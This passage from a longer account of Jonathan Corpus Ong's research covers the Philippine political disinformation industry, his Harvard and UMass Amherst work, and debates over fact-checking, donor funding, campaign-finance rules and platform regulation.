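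The main findings held up in the research by Gaw and colleagues, who found a hierarchy in which leaders planned the campaigns and dealt with the politician's representative, while the staff who wrote posts and ran fake accounts had no contact with the client. Covert campaigning was evidently not limited to one party. Five of the eight leaders had worked for more than one political camp. Of the fourteen staff, seven had worked for the administration side, five had worked for the opposition, and two did not disclose a side. Concealment had become more elaborate, and one strategist described agencies that existed only to hide the paper trail and dissolved when the job was done.

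Roles were more specialised than in 2018, with data analysts and standard procedures, and the organisation sounds more formal than the earlier loose network. Campaigns also focused more on praising the client than on attacking rivals. One strategist had helped present a candidate as the reincarnation of Manuel Quezon, a former president whom the candidate resembled, and admitted that this was stupid. *Chasing the Wind* (2026), a paper on the 2025 midterms, traces a shift from influencers with very large followings in 2016 to those with much smaller ones in 2019, and reports early use of generative AI in the 2025 campaigns. The 2018 study is therefore a better guide to who organises the work than to current techniques.

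Gaw and colleagues also explained the business differently, describing these teams as brokers who gain something by connecting others. Philippine politicians have long relied on local leaders to bring them votes in return for money or favours, and online teams now do a similar job while hiding whom they work for. Ong and Cabañes had mentioned this system of patronage but gave more attention to the habits of advertising. The two explanations are compatible. Advertising supplied the skills, but patronage better explains why politicians with weak parties and little ideology had a use for them.

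*Towards the Comparative Study of Domestic Influence Operations* (2026), by Ruijgrok, Berenschot and colleagues, supports this, drawing on 78 interviews with insiders in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. PR agencies led the work more often in the Philippines, where they also tend to lead ordinary election campaigns. In Indonesia, where campaigns centre on individual candidates, temporary and fragmented teams did it. In Thailand, state institutions were heavily involved. Ruijgrok and colleagues argue that influence operations take their form from competition among a country's elites, because those elites pay for them and often attach them to their official campaigns.

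Gaw, Agonos and Ruijgrok worked on both of these later studies, which may share some interviews, so they are not two separate confirmations. Neither studied voters, and the effect on elections remains unknown. There is slightly more evidence on spending. Internews' *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (2023) combined fieldwork with a computational search for covert influencers and estimated what campaigns spent on them. The Indonesian result fits the 2018 account least well. Indonesia also has a large advertising industry, so the presence of skilled and willing strategists can't by itself explain why they came to lead this work in the Philippines.

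## Harvard, the Amherst lab and the case for locally designed remedies

In 2020 Ong became a research fellow on the Technology and Social Change Project at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, while keeping his post at UMass Amherst. Joan Donovan, a specialist in online media manipulation, led the project. After spending the previous few years investigating who produces political deception, Ong now wrote more about the harm it does and who should decide how to fight it.

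In 2022 he won a $200,000 Andrew Carnegie Fellowship for a project called "The Human Costs of Disinformation". He had previously interviewed trolls. For this project, he planned to study the insecure jobs and online abuse faced by people who defend democracy in civil society groups, according to philstar.com's *Filipino disinformation scholar named 2022 Andrew Carnegie Fellow*. UMass Amherst dates the fellowship from September 2022 to August 2024, while the Shorenstein Center gives 2022 to 2025.

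Harvard closed Donovan's project in 2023. Semafor's *Harvard is shutting down a disinformation research hub* quoted an internal email from the centre's director, Nancy Gibbs, who wrote that a full faculty member had to lead every research project. Donovan was not a full faculty member. That December, as Montgomery (2023) reported in *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS*, Donovan alleged that donors tied to Meta, the owner of Facebook, had influenced the school. According to Quartz, her lawyers similarly claimed that the school had begun to target her team after taking money from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the foundation of Meta's founder. Harvard Kennedy School replied that it had looked for another faculty leader, had given the project more than a year to wind down and had not fired her. Gibbs gave the policy as the reason months before Donovan's public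 complaint, so the school did not invent it in response, though this doesn't prove it was the only reason.

Ong remained at the Shorenstein Center as a Schuster fellow in 2023–24 and then as a faculty affiliate. At Amherst he became founding director of the Global Technology for Social Justice Lab, or GloTech, which officially launched in April 2024. By that October, UMass Amherst (2024) was calling him a full professor. He has since become co-editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Cultural Studies*, a post he shares with Laura Guimaraes Correa in Brazil and Wen Jin in China (UMass Amherst, *Jonathan Corpus Ong Named Co-Editor-in-Chief of International Journal of Cultural Studies*).

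### Who pays for misinformation

In March 2022 Ong, Donovan and their colleague Gabrielle Lim held a two-day online workshop called "True Costs of Misinformation". More than 150 academics, journalists, activists and people from industry attended, about half of them from outside the United States. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could put a price on misinformation, and who should pay it. *True Costs of Misinformation* (Ong and Donovan, 2025) introduced a set of papers that grew out of the event.

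Donovan was interested in the economics of misinformation. Social media companies keep the profits from spreading it and leave other people to pay for the damage. She and Ong compare this damage to secondhand smoke. Epidemiologists measured the harm smoking did to bystanders and employers, including sick days and lost hours of work, and this helped bring about smoke-free rules. Ong and Donovan's example is Springfield, Ohio, where in September 2024 JD Vance, then a candidate for vice-president, spread a false story that Haitian migrants were eating residents' pets. Over the next week, public employees in the city dealt with at least 33 bomb threats, and schools and government buildings closed.

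Ong was more concerned with whose harms get counted. He told Hendrix that the world pays most attention to American and European elections, and that journalists and activists in the Global South are heard less often. Putting a monetary value on harms could make this worse, since a freelance reporter who has stopped writing because of threats probably can't document losses the way a hospital with an accounts department can. Ong and Donovan acknowledge the danger and cite Ong's research after Typhoon Haiyan, when aid agencies had turned survivors' complaints into figures for donors.

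The papers all use qualitative methods, and none puts a figure on the costs. Amogh Dhar Sharma, who examined the financing of disinformation in India, stressed how hard they are to quantify. The comparison with smoking also has an important limit, because epidemiologists could show that smoke causes disease, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure misinformation's effects on people. Some costs can be counted without settling that dispute. Springfield, for example, had to search its buildings for bombs whether or not the story had changed anyone's vote.

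### Marcos's victory

Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the 2022 election with more than half the vote. Ong told Hendrix that the Marcos family could not have repaired its reputation without YouTube, where an archive of videos presented the years of martial law as a golden age. But he disagreed with the common explanation that social media had fooled the poor into voting for Marcos. He also blamed failures on his own side, among academics, journalists, educators and the progressive movement.

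He was irritated by foreign reporters who mention that many Filipinos reach Facebook through Free Basics, its free but limited internet service. He said this should lead them to criticize Facebook, but they use it to suggest that the masses don't know any better. He told The Philippine STAR that there was little evidence that disinformation follows class lines, since those who spread it aim different stories at different groups. They aim stories about security, for instance, at the middle class.

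In *Parallel Public Spheres*, a fuller account of the election, Ong, Fallorina and colleagues (2022) argued that Marcos benefited from distortions of history that his supporters had planted years earlier. Scattered claims about martial law had by then merged into a single story in which the Marcoses were history's victims. They also found that the country had split into two information worlds, each with its own news, commentary and entertainment, and that people experienced the contest as all-out political war, with broken friendships and family quarrels. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Unmasking Influence Operations in the Philippines*, Leni Robredo, whom Marcos had just beaten, was the discussant when Ong and his co-author Jose Mari Lanuza presented the report at Harvard.

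The report also replaced the word "disinformation" with "influence operations", because many of the tactics used in 2022 involved no false claims for fact-checkers to correct. The example Ong gave Hendrix was Senator Imee Marcos, the candidate's sister, who posted parodies attacking Robredo on her official YouTube channel. Philippine rules restrict negative advertising, but the parodies were not quite advertising. The example is a good argument against relying on fact-checks but a weaker one for the new term, which usually implies concealment. Ong and colleagues describe influence operations as "neither illegal nor deceitful". That definition is loose enough to include much ordinary campaigning, yet it fits poorly with the fake profiles Ong had spent years studying.

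Ong is right to reject the idea that poor voters are especially gullible. Nobody has shown that they are, and in his fieldwork with television viewers he had already found them quick to question what they saw. But intelligent people can be deceived too. Someone who admires martial law because of a false video has been misled about something that matters, and Ong's own report says that such distortions "reaped benefits" for Marcos.

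A paper by Nicole Curato and Sofia Tomacruz in the "True Costs" collection suggests a way to resolve this. They studied a rumour that the Marcoses owned a hoard of gold and would share it with the people. Newsrooms debunked it, but it kept attracting support, partly because it let people imagine being prosperous. The people they spoke to tended to joke about politics and avoid the subject of corruption. A false story can apparently be useful to people who only half believe it. If so, "duped" is the wrong word for them, though nobody knows what share of Marcos's voters they made up.

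### Campaign money and "fake news" laws

Ong bases his preferred remedies on his interviews with people in the industry. He told Hendrix that public relations firms face the same light rules when working for politicians as when working for shampoo brands, and that some switch sides mid-campaign when their client is about to lose, hoping to win corporate accounts under the next administration. He wants political marketing to be more transparent and the firms to be held accountable for the toxic content of their campaigns.

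The Carnegie fellowship programme said that Ong's policy work had "influenced campaign finance reform in Philippine elections". Ong gave a more modest account on Reimagining the Internet a few months before the 2022 vote. He said he had been arguing for transparency for six years. He and LENTE, a legal group that works on voter education and access to voting, had met resistance from the industry whenever a measure might cost them money, even from people he had expected to be allies.

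The Senate also invited him to a series of hearings on disinformation, of which he had by then attended one and skipped one. He was not impressed by the main proposal, which was to define "fake news" in law and go after those who spread it. It came from the political opposition, and he urged them to look at Singapore and Malaysia, where he said such laws silence dissent and are used against the opposition. He also complained that the Senate kept summoning influencers to its inquiries but never the strategists who employed them. He told Hendrix that politicians owed those strategists a debt of gratitude for helping them win office.

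The Inquirer's *Fact-checking gaining force in PH; what's the next step?* (2023) describes two bills that senators had filed by February 2023. Jinggoy Estrada's bill would make it a crime to create or spread fake news. Grace Poe's would amend the code of conduct for public officials so that they do not become sources of misinformation themselves. Ong's warning applies well to Estrada's bill, since a government could use it against its critics. It applies less to Poe's, which is aimed at the people Ong calls the worst culprits in much of the Global South.

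Disclosure rules alone would probably miss a lot, since the throwaway agencies that Gaw and colleagues heard about would not disclose their work honestly. Inside information would help, and Ong wanted to make it easier to get. In early 2022 he was planning meetings where creative workers could talk about political clients they disliked, with protection for anyone who chose to go to a journalist or researcher. Whistleblowers could name strategists, whom Ong and Cabañes had promised not to identify.

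He had already featured some of these workers on *Catch Me If You Can*, a podcast he hosted with the journalist Kat Ventura. Trolls, influencers and strategists explained in their own voices how they got into the business, and the hosts added critical comments. The podcast ran for three seasons and, according to UMass Amherst, reached the top six of the Philippine podcast charts in May 2022.

### What activists told the Amherst lab

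Ong's criticism of foreign donors predates the lab. *Building Comprehensive Approaches to Combating Disinformation in Illiberal Settings* (Ong, 2021), an essay for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American funder, drew on research with thirty Philippine human rights organisations. Under Duterte, these organisations were preoccupied with survival, and those the government singled out often felt abandoned by their peers. Some large international organisations nevertheless relied on fact-checking, which is easy to export. Ong thought donors should help local groups build their own communications staff and cope with burnout. He also recommended forums where citizens hear evidence and discuss it. Participants at one such forum in the Philippines had talked about disinformation less as a matter of true and false than as part of a general dishonesty and unfairness in politics.

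GloTech took up the same questions across thirteen countries. Its report *Custom Built* (2024), by Ong, Lanuza, the American policy researcher Dean Jackson and four colleagues, came out of three workshops with 93 civil society leaders, held in Amherst and Rio de Janeiro in 2023 and 2024. The team also interviewed seventeen people who had played important roles in election coalitions and received 25 replies to a follow-up survey. Ong and Jackson summarised the report in an essay for Feldstein's collection *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

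The essay opens with a legal watchdog preparing for an election. Its foreign donors want it to do fact-checking and media literacy, though its skill is in legal advocacy. They require it to share data through a cumbersome tool that takes time and money to learn. Other members of its coalition are doing the same work for the same audience. Then the election passes, the grant ends, and the watchdog may have to lay off staff even if everyone considers the project a success. Ong and Jackson built this scene from experiences participants described. Some participants, including one who said "We are not your f—ing case study!", also complained that research partners from richer countries had poached their employees or collected stories of local horrors for use elsewhere.

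Ong called this an "illusion of inclusion" when he announced the report in *Invitation/new study*. The aid agencies' hotlines after Typhoon Haiyan followed a similar pattern.

The participants saw disinformation more as a problem of accountability than as a shortage of good information. They wanted investigations to expose who ordered and paid for campaigns, and more face-to-face work outside the big cities, which was hard to fund. "It's not sexy to do community dialogues," one said. Ong and Jackson recommended "big tent" coalitions, in which each group does what it is good at. They contrasted the Philippines, where many activists felt pushed into fact-checking and into competition with one another, with Brazil, where the partners included Greenpeace and campaigners for advertising reform. They also wanted governments to award more aid directly to local organisations, and funders to bring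 researchers and activists together repeatedly to build trust between them.

Ong and Jackson developed the argument in an academic journal article, *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong* (2026). Francis Allan Angelo, a Philippine newspaper columnist, highlighted one of its complaints in *Funders keep missing disinformation's real battleground* (2026), which was that Western governments had steered researchers towards Chinese and Russian propaganda when the people at the workshops were worried about politicians at home. A Brazilian participant said that work on foreign propaganda would come about 73rd on a list of priorities. Ong and Jackson also discuss the Pentagon's secret campaign during the Covid-19 pandemic, which used at least 300 fake accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit a Chinese vaccine. They noted that this caused little anger, even in the Philippines, and suggested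 that countries which receive American aid feel "obliged to be grateful" for it. Ong had used the same phrase about typhoon survivors in 2015.

These projects are good evidence that many activists resent the way donors treat them, but weaker evidence about what reduces disinformation. People who live on grants have an obvious interest in grants with fewer conditions, and a workshop on the failings of donors tends to attract people with grievances. Ong and Jackson point out that more than 80 percent of the 155 studies of remedies in a 2023 review came from the Global North, and they reasonably object when funders apply the results everywhere. But they have no comparable tests showing that community dialogues work. They took money from the kind of funders they criticise, including Luminate and the Open Society Foundations, which at least suggests that some donors were willing to listen.

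Ong has written little about artificial intelligence in this work. MediaWell's *The Global Majority Has its Own Counter-Disinformation Agenda* (January 2025), the team's summary of *Custom Built*, argues that treating disinformation as mainly a technological problem makes voters look helpless and lets politicians and PR firms escape notice. It adds that the point "extends easily" to worries about AI.

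### In defence of fact-checks and platform rules

Fact-checkers have a good answer to some of this. Nobody can hold a politician to account for a lie without first showing that it is a lie, so the investigations Ong wants depend partly on the work he thinks donors overfund. Fact-checks can also reach more people in a campaign of a few months than community dialogues, which reach only those who attend. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Combating misinformation with Election Coalitions* (2024), a speaker who had worked for the British charity Full Fact and for Google called election coalitions "quite a magical way of scaling" journalists' and campaigners' work.

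Ong accepts more of this than his criticism of donors might suggest. He told The Philippine STAR that fact-checking was still the front line of defence, though it needed to be paired with efforts to understand why people believe what they do. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. In *Tech Bro Power Play*, Divon and Ong (2025) warned that doing the same elsewhere would leave a "dangerous void", and they blamed Meta for having made newsrooms and charities dependent on its money. Their warning implies that the partnerships were doing something useful. The Marcos gold rumour is better evidence for Ong's side, because it remained effective even though fact-checkers had done their job.

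One argument for regulating the platforms is that Philippine politicians, who are the strategists' clients, would have to pass and enforce the campaign spending laws Ong favours. The journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, has argued that the United States should bring its own technology companies under control. That would affect every troll operation that uses Facebook or YouTube, without giving a Philippine president any new power over speech. Ong told Hendrix that he saw his work as complementary to this, although he thought debates about platforms often overlooked the local politicians responsible.

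Brazil, his main example of a successful coalition, complicates his position further because part of the success came from the state. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court ordered the removal of false content before the 2022 election and cut off advertising income from videos that looked like propaganda for then-president Jair Bolsonaro. The MediaWell article credits civil society's partnership with the court and admits that activists in other countries can't always count on one like it. So Ong seems to object less to regulation itself than to giving it to governments that would abuse it. He even worried about platforms acting too boldly on their own in the Philippines. He told Hendrix that if they removed official accounts, the Marcos government might retaliate, and Filipinos could lose access to a platform altogether.

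With Tom Divon, Ong called on the companies to set up regional moderation centres staffed by well-paid experts who know the local languages and politics. He has also spoken in favour of making platforms disclose which local contractors they use for moderation. His first attempt at interviews had failed because this work was kept secret.

Neither approach has much funding now. The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, in early 2025, and Jackson (2025), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, judged the resulting gap too large to fill. Ong and Jackson see a chance for activists in the Global Majority to set their own priorities, but the community work they recommend needs long-term funding more than most. Meanwhile, the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* found that the country's 2025 midterm campaigns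 were organised much as before.
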